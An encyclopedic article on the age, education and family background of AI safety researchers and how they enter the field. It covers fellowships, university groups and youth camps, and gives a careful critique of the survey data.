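# Age, elite education and socioeconomic background of AI safety researchers

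## How people enter AI safety research

AI safety research is technical and policy research aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Most of the technical work consists of experiments on existing models, for example to test whether a model can deceive its users or to trace which computations inside it produce an answer. A smaller group of researchers works on theory, proving theorems or designing mathematical frameworks for systems that nobody has built yet. Policy researchers study how governments and companies might regulate, test or restrict advanced AI. People in the field "strongly disagree on what will or won't work", according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

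The field's boundaries are also unsettled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest account, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. A neighbouring community, usually called AI ethics, concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause. Ahmed and colleagues note in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people often cast the two groups as opponents.

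Any headcount depends on where one draws that line. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical, up from 400 in 2022. The total adds up staff estimates for individual organisations, based on searches and visits to their websites, so it covers people at organisations known for AI safety. An academic objected in the comments that this misses many researchers who do the same work under another label. The list also overcounts. Apart Research appears twice, and an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which is listed with 25 people, guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. The figure is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

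### Who employs them

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety teams, and many researchers believe that only a company job gives them proper access to the newest models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, give researchers more freedom to choose and publish their work, but they depend on donations. At universities, professors lead research groups and supervise doctoral students; the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is an early example. Governments started later but hired quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had 50 technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, more than any company on the list. Anthropic had the most among the companies, with 40. These figures are an outsider's estimates and are more than a year old.

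Private funders pay for many researchers but employ few directly. The most important funder for this subject is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A team of 11 there works on what it calls capacity-building and most others call field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training, funding or placing them. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Asya, who is on the team. Its grantees include nearly every kind of programme that a newcomer is likely to encounter.

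### The usual route

People commonly enter AI safety research by first encountering the field, then studying on their own or doing a part-time project, then completing a fellowship, and then getting a job or a grant. Unlike medicine, the field has no fixed sequence of exams and posts. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to allow about a year for study and job hunting, and to look for work through people more than through job boards.

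People first encounter AI safety through a course, a student club or an online forum. The largest course provider is probably BlueDot Impact, which says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Participants read, write and then discuss the material on video calls in groups of about eight. They need a basic understanding of how developers train language models, which they can get from a two-hour online primer.

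University groups are student-run clubs that introduce students to AI safety through reading groups, talks and projects. Kairos, a field-building nonprofit, supports them through its Pathfinder programme. Asya describes Adam, a student who joined a reading group run by Harvard's club and made most of his close friends there. At one of the club's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then did a fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his studies and has worked at Redwood since. Online forums can take longer to draw people into the field. Ryan Kidd, who now runs the MATS fellowship, read the discussion site LessWrong at school but did not take advanced AI seriously as a near-term prospect until about 2020, when he was doing a doctorate in physics.

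BlueDot Impact describes its courses as the main entry point into the field, but the evidence for that is mixed. When Coefficient Giving asked 329 people in 2023 for the main influences on their careers, 82 named a university group and only five named the online course that BlueDot had taken over. However, the university groups often taught from that course (Adam's reading group did), and BlueDot has grown a lot since.

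**Self-study or a part-time project** comes next. People who want to do empirical work need to program in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus, probability and deep learning. Much of the teaching material is free. ARENA, an intensive engineering course in London, has put its whole curriculum online, so people who don't get a place can work through it alone, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). Beginners can try research through SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, run by Kairos, which pairs them with a mentor remotely for three months. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week and need no previous research experience, although some projects require particular skills. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and was open to undergraduates, doctoral students and working professionals.

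ML4Good runs nine-day bootcamps for about 20 people at a time and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as taking a BlueDot course or attending events at a local university group (ML4Good, 2026).

A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually lasting a few months, in which newcomers do a research project under a mentor, often with a stipend (a living allowance without the security or benefits of a salaried job). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of writing about hiring in the field, calls fellowships the default way in for researchers. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, about twice the estimated size of the whole field a year earlier. Some people do two fellowships and are counted twice, and many programmes are short or remote, but the comparison still gives an idea of how fast newcomers are arriving relative to the size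 of the field.

The fellowship that comes up most often is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs fellows in Berkeley and London with established researchers. MATS counted 631 alumni in 2026. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Applicants choose among seven broad tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity, and then among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* announcement, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and get unstuck. They usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. Those who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded work, and about 80% of recent applicants for this extension got it.

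MATS asks that fellows be at least 18 and, with rare exceptions, commit 40 hours a week to the programme. It does not ask for previous experience in AI safety. Applications for the summer 2027 programme open on 17 December 2026.

**A job or a grant** is the last step. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research contributors, who carry out the experiments or proofs, from research leads, who propose projects and set direction. Newcomers mostly start as contributors. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than other fellowships do. Little is known about what happens to fellows from other programs.

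People who would rather pursue their own research agenda can look for a grant or a residency. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year and pays them a salary for 6 to 24 months. Residents have to work full-time, at least a third of it in person at a MATS office. Applicants need a serious research agenda, so in practice the residency suits people who have already done a fellowship or something equivalent.

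In practice, people skip steps or take them out of order. Marius Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate in machine learning when he began grant-funded safety research on the side in 2022. He paused the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. According to MATS, another of its alumni, now on its staff, discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics doctorate, left the doctorate in early 2018 to become a software engineer, and took a first AI safety course only in 2024.

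### A short history

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first planned to build a safe superhuman AI and later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They and a small circle around them had no capable systems to experiment on, so they worked from decision theory, probability and thought experiments (Burden and colleagues, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Yudkowsky's long series of essays and the founding of LessWrong gave the circle a readership between 2006 and 2009. Yudkowsky's institute also had private donors before the end of the 2000s, including the investor Peter Thiel (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research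 Institute*).

Burden and colleagues think that the attention Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* received after it came out in 2014, together with progress in deep learning, drew researchers and funding to the field. Much of this growth came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer donations and careers to where they do the most good, and which had student clubs and wealthy donors. Hobbhahn got his copy of *Superintelligence* from someone in his first week at university, in 2015. Most academics kept their distance. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently they regarded the subject as "very fringe". The large intake began around 2022, when MATS, which Stanford students had started the year before, was running its first programmes. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried put a great deal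 of money into the field that year, until his exchange went bankrupt and his fund dissolved, but the field kept growing. Of the 69 separate technical organisations in the 2025 headcount, 44 date from 2022 or later, including Harvard's student club, and only five from before 2016. Transformer reported that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

### Four kinds of age, and two kinds of advantage

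Very few people of any age could have worked in AI safety for 15 years, since hardly any of the organisations existed 15 years ago. Being new to the field does not mean that a researcher is young or has little work experience, because they may have spent years in another occupation first.

People can have long careers but little experience in AI safety, or the reverse. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 people trying to move into the field from technology, law, government and elsewhere. They had an average of 15 years of work experience, and some had more than 30, but they were beginners in AI safety. One research manager at MATS had been a senior software developer for 18 years, and another had analysed data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team for seven. By contrast, Asya describes a student who began meeting others to discuss catastrophic risk as a Harvard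 freshman, later directed the university's AI safety club and went on to OpenAI. By then he had several years of experience in AI safety but no earlier career.

Many sources call fellows "junior" or "early-career", but it is usually unsafe to infer age from these terms, or from "senior". For hiring and mentoring, a senior researcher is someone who can set a research agenda and supervise others, and that person could be 28 or 60.

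An elite education means a place at a selective university, while socioeconomic background means the income, wealth, education and occupation of the family a person grew up in. Family wealth makes an elite education easier to get, so the two often go together, but a scholarship student can attend Harvard without coming from a wealthy family, and an heir can graduate from a little-known college. A CV shows a person's education but not their family background. MATS's description of the profile section of its Residency application, for example, includes applicants' current affiliation and highest degree but nothing about their parents' work or income. Such forms can be used to count applicants with doctorates, but not those who grew up poor.

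## What is known about age, degrees and class

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers. The available figures come from one survey of researchers, the records and alumni surveys of one fellowship, and several surveys of related groups such as machine-learning researchers and effective altruists. These sources give a rough idea of researchers' ages and degrees, a rougher idea of which universities they attended, and no information about their family backgrounds.

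### Age

The most direct evidence on age comes from a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on the part of technical AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, ran the survey. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that a majority were under 30. About 40% had spent two or more years in the area, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. The sample is a good size, equal to about a fifth of the technical workforce in the 2025 headcount.

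The respondents may not represent the field. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of them by posting a Google form on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and promising to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. One commenter expected such a form to attract people who were more junior than the field as a whole, less involved in it and often without a full-time job, since they would value their time less. The commenter also suspected that many of the "leaders" ran young and poorly funded organisations, but called all of this speculation.

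The survey team said that about 80% of respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The form took about 15 minutes, so the donation was equivalent to $160 per hour of a respondent's time.

This reply is convincing on whether the respondents worked in the field, but much less convincing on whether they were younger than their colleagues. A 24-year-old on a stipend would count as funded. OpenAI would appear on the list of employers even if only one respondent worked there, and the list also includes MATS and the Astra Fellowship, where respondents may have been trainees. If 75% had more than a year's experience and only 40% had two years, roughly a third were in their second year.

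AE Studio's other survey answers the objection better. The company posted a second form on the same two forums, for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. About 250 people answered, and most were over 30. If the forums simply attracted young people, this sample should have been young too. The alignment form could still have drawn unusually junior alignment researchers, so the exact share under 30 is unknown, but alignment researchers are probably younger than effective altruists in general.

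Respondents to the feedback survey for EA Global Bay Area, a large effective altruism conference held in February 2025, had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29. One attendee had guessed that the average age there was lower, in the mid-20s. AI safety recruits from the effective altruism movement, but the conference is for the whole movement, so these figures include many people who do other work.

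The effective altruism movement has also aged. The median age was 27 in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had 2,166 valid responses, up from 25 in 2014. It reached 31 by 2024. People kept joining in their twenties (the median age at first involvement was 24), but not fast enough to offset the ageing of existing members. There seems to be no comparable series for AI safety researchers, so it is hard to say whether the field is getting older or whether new arrivals keep its average age down.

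*Expert Survey* (2025), a poll about research priorities in AI reliability and security, found that respondents had most commonly spent 5 to 10 years in their main area of expertise. The next most common answer was 3 to 5 years, ahead of "more than 10 years". About half of the respondents held academic positions. Someone who started in machine learning at 22 would be 27 to 32 after 5 to 10 years, which would fit AE Studio's result, but career changers could be any age.

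### Is machine learning just as young?

Most technical AI safety work is a kind of machine learning, and machine-learning researchers are young too. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them about risks from advanced AI, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The analysis of the interviews estimated each person's age by adding 22 to the number of years since they finished their first degree. For the 95 people with the necessary dates, the mean was about 31 and the median 30. The true averages are probably a little higher, because anyone who graduated after 22 is older than the estimate. The interviewees included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors.

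*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of what AI researchers and the public believe about AI consciousness, gives self-reported ages for 541 AI researchers. About 9% were 18 to 25, 60% were 26 to 35, 21% were 36 to 45, and 11% were older. Overall, 68% of the researchers were 35 or younger, compared with 32% of the study's general public sample.

These bands do not line up with AE Studio's cut-off of 30, so the comparison is rough. A majority of the 541 researchers would be under 30 only if about 70% of those in the 26-to-35 band were 26 to 29, which seems unlikely. If ages were spread evenly within the band, about a third of the whole sample would be under 30 and the median would be about 33.

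The size of the age gap depends on which comparison one trusts. Compared with Gates's interviewees, alignment researchers look hardly any younger than other people who submit papers to the big conferences, but compared with the larger sample they look perhaps a few years younger. Either way, much of the field's youth seems to reflect the youth of machine learning as a whole, and some of the rest is to be expected in a field that grows quickly and takes in many newcomers. There are no age figures for the policy side of AI safety.

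### Degrees

Nearly all the evidence on degrees comes from MATS. In the first half of 2024 or so, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40%, and a PhD for 20%.

Twenty percent of 72 is about 14 people, so a few more replies from alumni with doctorates would have raised the percentage noticeably. The question also counted only degrees already earned, and several respondents were partway through a doctorate. One had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London, and another was about to pause one to join Anthropic. The share with some doctoral training must therefore be higher than 20%. MATS's report on a newer survey, answered by 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, covered their employers,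 funding and publications but not their degrees.

Doctorates are far more common among AI researchers in general. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to their summer 2024 survey. Of the respondents, 71% had a PhD and another 22% had some other graduate degree, so 93% had a postgraduate qualification, compared with 60% of the MATS alumni.

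Part of this difference comes from whom each survey reached. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed people who had written AI papers since 2020, and 77% of those who answered worked at universities or research organisations, where jobs often require a doctorate. Only 7.6% responded, and people with doctorates may have been more likely to answer a university's questionnaire. MATS takes people at the start of a research career. A fairer test would compare published AI researchers with published AI safety researchers, or with MATS's mentors, but nobody seems to have collected the degree data this would need.

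There is more data on MATS applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education of everyone who completed an application for cohorts 6 to 10 (cohort 10 ran in summer 2026). The last column of the table below is the sum of the four shares.

| Cohort | Applications | Doctorate | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
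| 6 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

From cohort 6 to cohort 9, the share of applicants with a master's or doctorate rose steadily from 52% to 64%, and the share with a doctorate from 20% to 28%. In cohort 10, the doctoral share fell to 8%.

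The drop in the doctoral share is probably not real, or at least much smaller than it looks. The shares for cohort 10 add up to only 75% because MATS leaves out applicants with no recorded education level, about 550 people. The doctoral share would be about 11% if these applicants resembled the others, and 33% if they all had doctorates.

The absolute numbers also look odd. Between cohorts 9 and 10, the number of applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's rose by about 70%, and the number with a master's rose by about 50%. If the table is right, the number with doctorates halved, from roughly 360 to 180, even though the programme attracted far more applicants than ever. A change in the form, or in how MATS coded the answers, seems more likely than a real fall. The table comes from a review of selection that MATS (2026) produced in May, which lists several other faults in the application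 data, including two swapped panels of follow-up questions on the cohort 10 form.

In MATS's table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose with each cohort until cohort 10, for which the figures are incomplete. According to MATS's written summary of the table, however, the bachelor's share has grown across cohorts, the doctoral share has shrunk modestly, and applicants are slowly becoming less formally credentialed. The summary is either wrong or describes a different table, so the figures for cohorts 6 to 9 are a better source to quote.

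Applicants are also not fellows. MATS made about 120 offers for cohort 10, so the table mostly describes people who did not get in.

### Universities

No one seems to have published a count of where AI safety researchers studied, either for an organisation's staff or for a programme's fellows. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who took part in nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, a fellowship in AI governance, to trace how people move between fellowships. Clay left the role of academic background as an open question for others. LinkedIn profiles often include universities and graduation dates, so someone could use the same dataset to count universities, and to estimate ages the way the analysis of Gates's interviews did. Clay shares the data only on request because it contains personal information.

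The closest thing to a count is a survey that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran between September and November 2020. It covered about 200 people, most of whom did or were interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-run future and includes reducing risk from AI as a large part. Of those surveyed, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, based on an average of two international rankings, and 44% had been undergraduates at one. Including the University of California, Berkeley, which narrowly missed the top 15, would raise the 61% to 66%. In addition, 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one, which is close to what one might expect among MATS alumni if doctoral students are included.

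The 44% is very high, but the survey was by invitation only, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people doing valuable work, some because its staff did not know them well and others because it had misjudged them. If a funder meets people mainly through a few universities, a survey of the people it knows will include many graduates of those universities, even if the rest of the field has few.

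In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, which anyone in the movement could take, only about 15% of respondents had been undergraduates at a university on the same list, a third of Open Philanthropy's figure. The invitations and real differences between longtermists and other effective altruists could both have contributed to the gap, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects. Elite education was still common in the open survey. In the 2024 round, almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25.

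Elite universities were also unevenly represented relative to their size. Oxford and Cambridge had each educated 8% of Open Philanthropy's respondents as undergraduates, and MIT had educated 7%. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates at the time, compared with about 12,000 each at Oxford and Cambridge, so an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were closer to those of Oxford and Cambridge. But 7% of a sample of 200 is only 14 people, so a couple of friends of the funder's staff could noticeably change a small university's rate.

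Machine learning researchers as a whole seem less concentrated at top universities than Open Philanthropy's respondents. Gates's sample included 72 academics at universities with an overall ranking from U.S. News & World Report, and the median rank was 60. The comparison is loose because these are the universities where people worked or studied in 2022, not necessarily where they took their first degrees. But if the two groups had been equally concentrated, the median would have been much closer to 1.

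The 2020 survey supports only the claim that an elite education was normal among longtermists whom the field's most important funder already knew and thought highly of. It predates the large intake that began around 2022, so most of today's researchers could not have been in it. The share of today's researchers who went to elite universities could be close to 61% or well below it.

### Family background

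No survey or application dataset on AI safety researchers seems to include their parents' income, occupation or education, so any estimate of how many grew up rich or poor is a guess. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers applicants' gender and race but not their class background, and only from cohort 7 on, because the programme collected no demographic data before then.

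The closest figures are for effective altruists. In a 2020 Rethink Priorities survey, 17.2% of respondents said they were in the first generation of their family to go to university. The share was 11.5% among those living in the United States and 20.5% among those in the United Kingdom. For comparison, 33% of American students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college, and roughly 15% of Harvard students were the first in their families to attend.

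This suggests that American effective altruists come from educated families about as often as Harvard students do. The comparison is rough, because respondents had not necessarily studied in the country where they lived, and because the share of first-generation students has been falling, which makes it hard to compare people of different ages. Parents' education is also a poor guide to how much money a family has, since a schoolteacher's child and a banker's child would both count as having educated parents.

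Rethink Priorities also asked whether financial or employment instability had been a major source of worry in respondents' childhoods. Only a small minority said it often or always had. The question is not standard, so there is no general-population figure for comparison, and the answers partly depend on how anxious a person is.

These results may not apply to AI safety researchers, although many of them came through effective altruism. If they attended elite universities as often as Open Philanthropy's respondents did, one would expect few first-generation students among them, but that estimate would rest on two samples, neither of which represents AI safety researchers. MATS could easily add a question about parents' education, which economists use to measure class among American scientists, to its application form. For the summer 2026 programme alone, 2,210 people completed that form.

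## Recruiting school pupils and undergraduates

AI safety researchers are young partly because field-builders seek out young people. Summer camps and online courses introduce school pupils to AI safety, usually alongside several other subjects. University groups recruit students a few years later and seem to bring many more people into the field.

### Camps and courses for school pupils

| Programme | Ages | Format | Price or award | Status in 2026 |
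|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | School age | Camp of about 10 days | Free | Has run every year since 2012 |
| ESPR | 16–19 | Camp of 11 days | Free, with help for travel | Running |
| PAIR | 16–21 | Camp of 11 days | Free, with help for travel | Running |
| Non-Trivial | Before university | Online research programmes | Free, with grants and prizes for some | Running |
| Leaf | Teenagers | Online courses | Parents pay what they can | Running |
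| Atlas Fellowship | 13 or 14 to 19 | Camp of 11 days | $50,000 award, later $10,000 | Closed in November 2023 |

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, takes about 30 pupils already strong in mathematics or science. Three of a recent intake had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to SPARC's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026*, a request for donations, pupils take classes in estimation, causal inference, topology and type theory, and people who have worked at MATS and BlueDot teach them about AI safety. A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets. The camp also tries to teach what its organisers call agency, roughly the habit of starting things without waiting for permission, so pupils run their own projects, such as building a zip line to carry food between buildings.

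A former participant writes in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, started the SPARC camp to interest maths students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and that its scope later widened. The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run. Quantitative trading firms have contributed $120,000, and the organisers want other donors so that these firms are not the only sponsors.

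ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, began in 2016 as an offshoot of SPARC. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, now runs it with money from Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic fund, according to ESPR. Its subjects range from game theory and cryptography to AI and cognitive science. PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, is a sister camp about how current AI systems work and how they relate to mathematical theories of the human mind. Both took place in Somerset, England, in summer 2026, as FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* had announced.

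Open Philanthropy also funded ESPR, with $340,000 over two years and a later grant of $4.7 million. In *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, it said it made the smaller grant because it expected the camp to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact".

Non-Trivial can take many more pupils because it teaches online. It initially offered 14- to 20-year-olds $500 each for eight weeks of work on a research, policy or entrepreneurial project (McIntyre, *Non-Trivial Fellowship*). It received more than 25,000 applications in its first year, according to the EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*. It has since merged its administration with Leaf, which runs courses for a similar age group. Leaf and Non-Trivial's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026) reports that, in the year so far, 3,823 people applied to Non-Trivial's introductory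 research programme, 532 got in and 417 finished, while a more selective summer fellowship took 137 people, of whom 125 finished. The median score on a puzzle test among those accepted to the introductory programme was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults.

The Atlas Fellowship spent far more per pupil. In 2022, its first year, it offered about 100 pupils $50,000 each (fellows in India got less) and a free summer programme in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, had each given it $5 million by that July, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* (2023). It looked for intellectual ability, curiosity and agency. It counted olympiad medals or an SAT score of at least 1500 out of 1600 as signs of ability, and pupils from other backgrounds could show theirs by solving puzzles in the application. The first year had 111 fellows from 18 countries,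 including four from one English private school, according to *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*.

Atlas cut the award to $10,000 in its second year and then closed. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas Vollmer gave three reasons for closing: funders were unlikely to support the hundreds of pupils a year he had hoped for, the programme had been less successful than he expected, and he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety directly. One of Atlas's two main funders had collapsed a year earlier.

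SPARC's budget comes to $3,300 to $5,000 per pupil. Non-Trivial spent about $300,000 on its two 2026 programmes, or roughly $550 to $720 for each pupil who finished, depending on how many finished both. Atlas's original award alone was at least ten times what SPARC spends per pupil.

### From the reading group to a fellowship

Gabriel Mukobi, a second-year Stanford student who cared about animal welfare, was on a gap year when he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, and he found it hard to believe. According to a Washington Post story that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), he then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 the progress of AI had made the warnings seem more plausible to him. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment.

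Mukobi planned to recruit a broad group of students and move the most promising ones on to further work. In September he emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a student-led seminar on AI safety that counted for course credit. Anyone who came to the half-hour introduction got free bubble tea. Students in groups like this one read recent papers and books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which is about threats to humanity's survival, and meet to discuss them. About 100 students had completed Stanford's introductory or intermediate discussions by July 2023. Mukobi, then 23, had just graduated and was starting a master's in computer science.

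Much of the recruiting at Georgia Tech happened through personal contact, as it had for Adam at Harvard. Yixiong, an organiser, had dinner with a newcomer, Parv, and over the next week made him an organiser too. Parv went on to the Astra Fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. They both also took an interest in the research of another member, Glenn, who is now in the extension phase of MATS and starting an organisation.

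These stories come from a review of the 2025–26 academic year by the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, which also published unusually complete figures. Its introductory courses drew 359 applications and accepted about 169 people. Of these, 70 were undergraduates, 52 were master's students, 20 were doctoral students and 27 were not students, so even a student club recruits many people past undergraduate age.

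About half of the participants in the technical course dropped out, compared with 15% in the policy course. Many who stayed enrolled stopped doing the reading. The group also tried self-study cohorts for about 40 people, two of whom still work with it, and six student research projects, two of which it expects to be publishable. People who finish the introductory course generally do not yet meet the standard for a fellowship like MATS, and Georgia Tech has few professors working on AI safety who could supervise them in the meantime.

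The organisers concluded that they should spend most of their time on a few promising people. They recommend one-to-one conversations above almost everything else, because in their experience a student has to hear from someone often before considering a different career.

### Kairos and the spread of university groups

In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid student organisers directly, offering undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year plus $14,500 for health insurance, and their groups up to $100,000 for expenses. In July 2025 it handed this support over to Kairos, whose Pathfinder programme gives each group $500 to start and then pays for meals, rooms and other expenses according to a budget. Organisers spend the money with a capped card, and also get regular calls with an experienced organiser, workshops, and a library of articles on running a group. Kairos said total funding for groups would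 stay at a similar level, but only selected graduate students could receive a personal stipend.

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos (2026) has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programmes, not just university groups, for the next two years. It plans to fund regional organisers who each look after several groups, and to send organisers to live near other groups and help them. It has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for about 30 people at a time. Kairos considers short workshops the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time.

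Kairos still mostly waits for a student to come forward and start a group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for founders on campuses that have none. The initiative counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and it offers to do some of the early organising for students who are too busy or nervous to start alone. Its list of 36 priority campuses includes New York University, which the Washington Post said had a group in 2023, so the group had presumably folded before the list was made.

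### Why recruiters start early

Students have less to give up than people with careers. A second-year student can change course or spend a summer on a research project without losing a salary, while a 40-year-old engineer with a mortgage may have to take a large pay cut. The founders of the Atlas Fellowship argued that talented pupils waste their school years on activities like rowing to get into Harvard, and that with money and the right people around them, they could start working on important problems immediately.

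Students also have long careers ahead of them. Defenders of Atlas argued that $50,000 is a small price for changing what a very able person does for a whole working life. That argument depends on the programme changing the person's career, so spending on students who were already heading towards AI safety, or who lose interest at 20, brings no return.

They are also easier to reach by mailing list than mid-career engineers or civil servants. Mukobi could write to much of Stanford with one email. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an earlier set of organisers at Georgia Tech added an AI safety track to the university's main AI hackathon, and about half of those who submitted an entry went on to take the introductory course or become active members.

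When Open Philanthropy began to prioritise risks from AI in 2016, its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky thought working on them offered little status or money. According to the Washington Post, the organisation therefore set out to train young people who would join leading companies and press for change from inside.

### Are younger researchers easier to convince?

The evidence that less experienced researchers are more receptive to concerns about AI risk dates mostly from 2022. Between June and August of that year, the AI Impacts project asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Those with five years of experience or less rated this as more likely than their seniors did. Marius Hobbhahn talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and also had the impression that the less experienced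 ones were more sympathetic.

Both results compare junior researchers with senior ones, so they provide little evidence about undergraduates and none about 16-year-olds. The survey also found that people who had thought more about advanced AI were more worried about it. If junior researchers had thought about it more, age itself may not matter much. Hobbhahn's impression could partly reflect how senior academics respond to a doctoral student who brings them an unfamiliar idea.

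A later test is hard to find, and much has changed since 2022. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent deep learning researchers, both spoke publicly about the dangers in 2023. Mukobi had planned in 2022 to avoid professors who did not already share his group's concerns, because he feared for the group's reputation. In 2025–26, organisers at Georgia Tech met individually with about eight professors who were new to the group, and more than six faculty members have since said they would contribute to an AI safety research centre. Recruiters who assume that senior academics will not listen could be out of date, although these professors were not a random sample.

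### How many stay, and at what cost

Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and then checked each case by hand, a method that probably missed some people. Kairos believes that a large share of the 80 would not have got these jobs without its programmes. It cites surveys taken before and after the programmes, and says many of these people had dealt with no other organisation in the field.

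Eighty is impressive for an organisation founded in 2024, but it is hard to turn into a success rate. Kairos's SPAR programme expects to take more than 500 people in its current round alone, so most participants are either still on their way into the field or doing something else. SPAR also takes doctoral students and professionals, so some of the 80 were probably not recruited as undergraduates.

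Georgia Tech's group placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships or full-time jobs in a year when it accepted about 169 people. The ratio is around 9%, but it isn't a true placement rate, because some of those placed had joined earlier and some recent joiners may be placed later. The group calls the year an outlier. It also reports that almost everyone who got into a competitive fellowship had shown an interest in AI safety early on, which suggests that the group often helps people who were already inclined to do this work. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of career influences also has a selection problem, because it did not include people who attended a group and left.

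There is even less data on school programmes. Leaf and Non-Trivial traced more than 500 recent alumni and found over 40 with a role at an AI safety or effective altruism organisation. This suggests that at most 8% of those traced have a role in AI safety, since the 40 include people who organise effective altruism clubs or work on biosecurity. Over half of the alumni who reported their university are at an Ivy League university or one of the world's top ten. Many would have got in without the programmes, given that their median puzzle score was near the 99.9th percentile.

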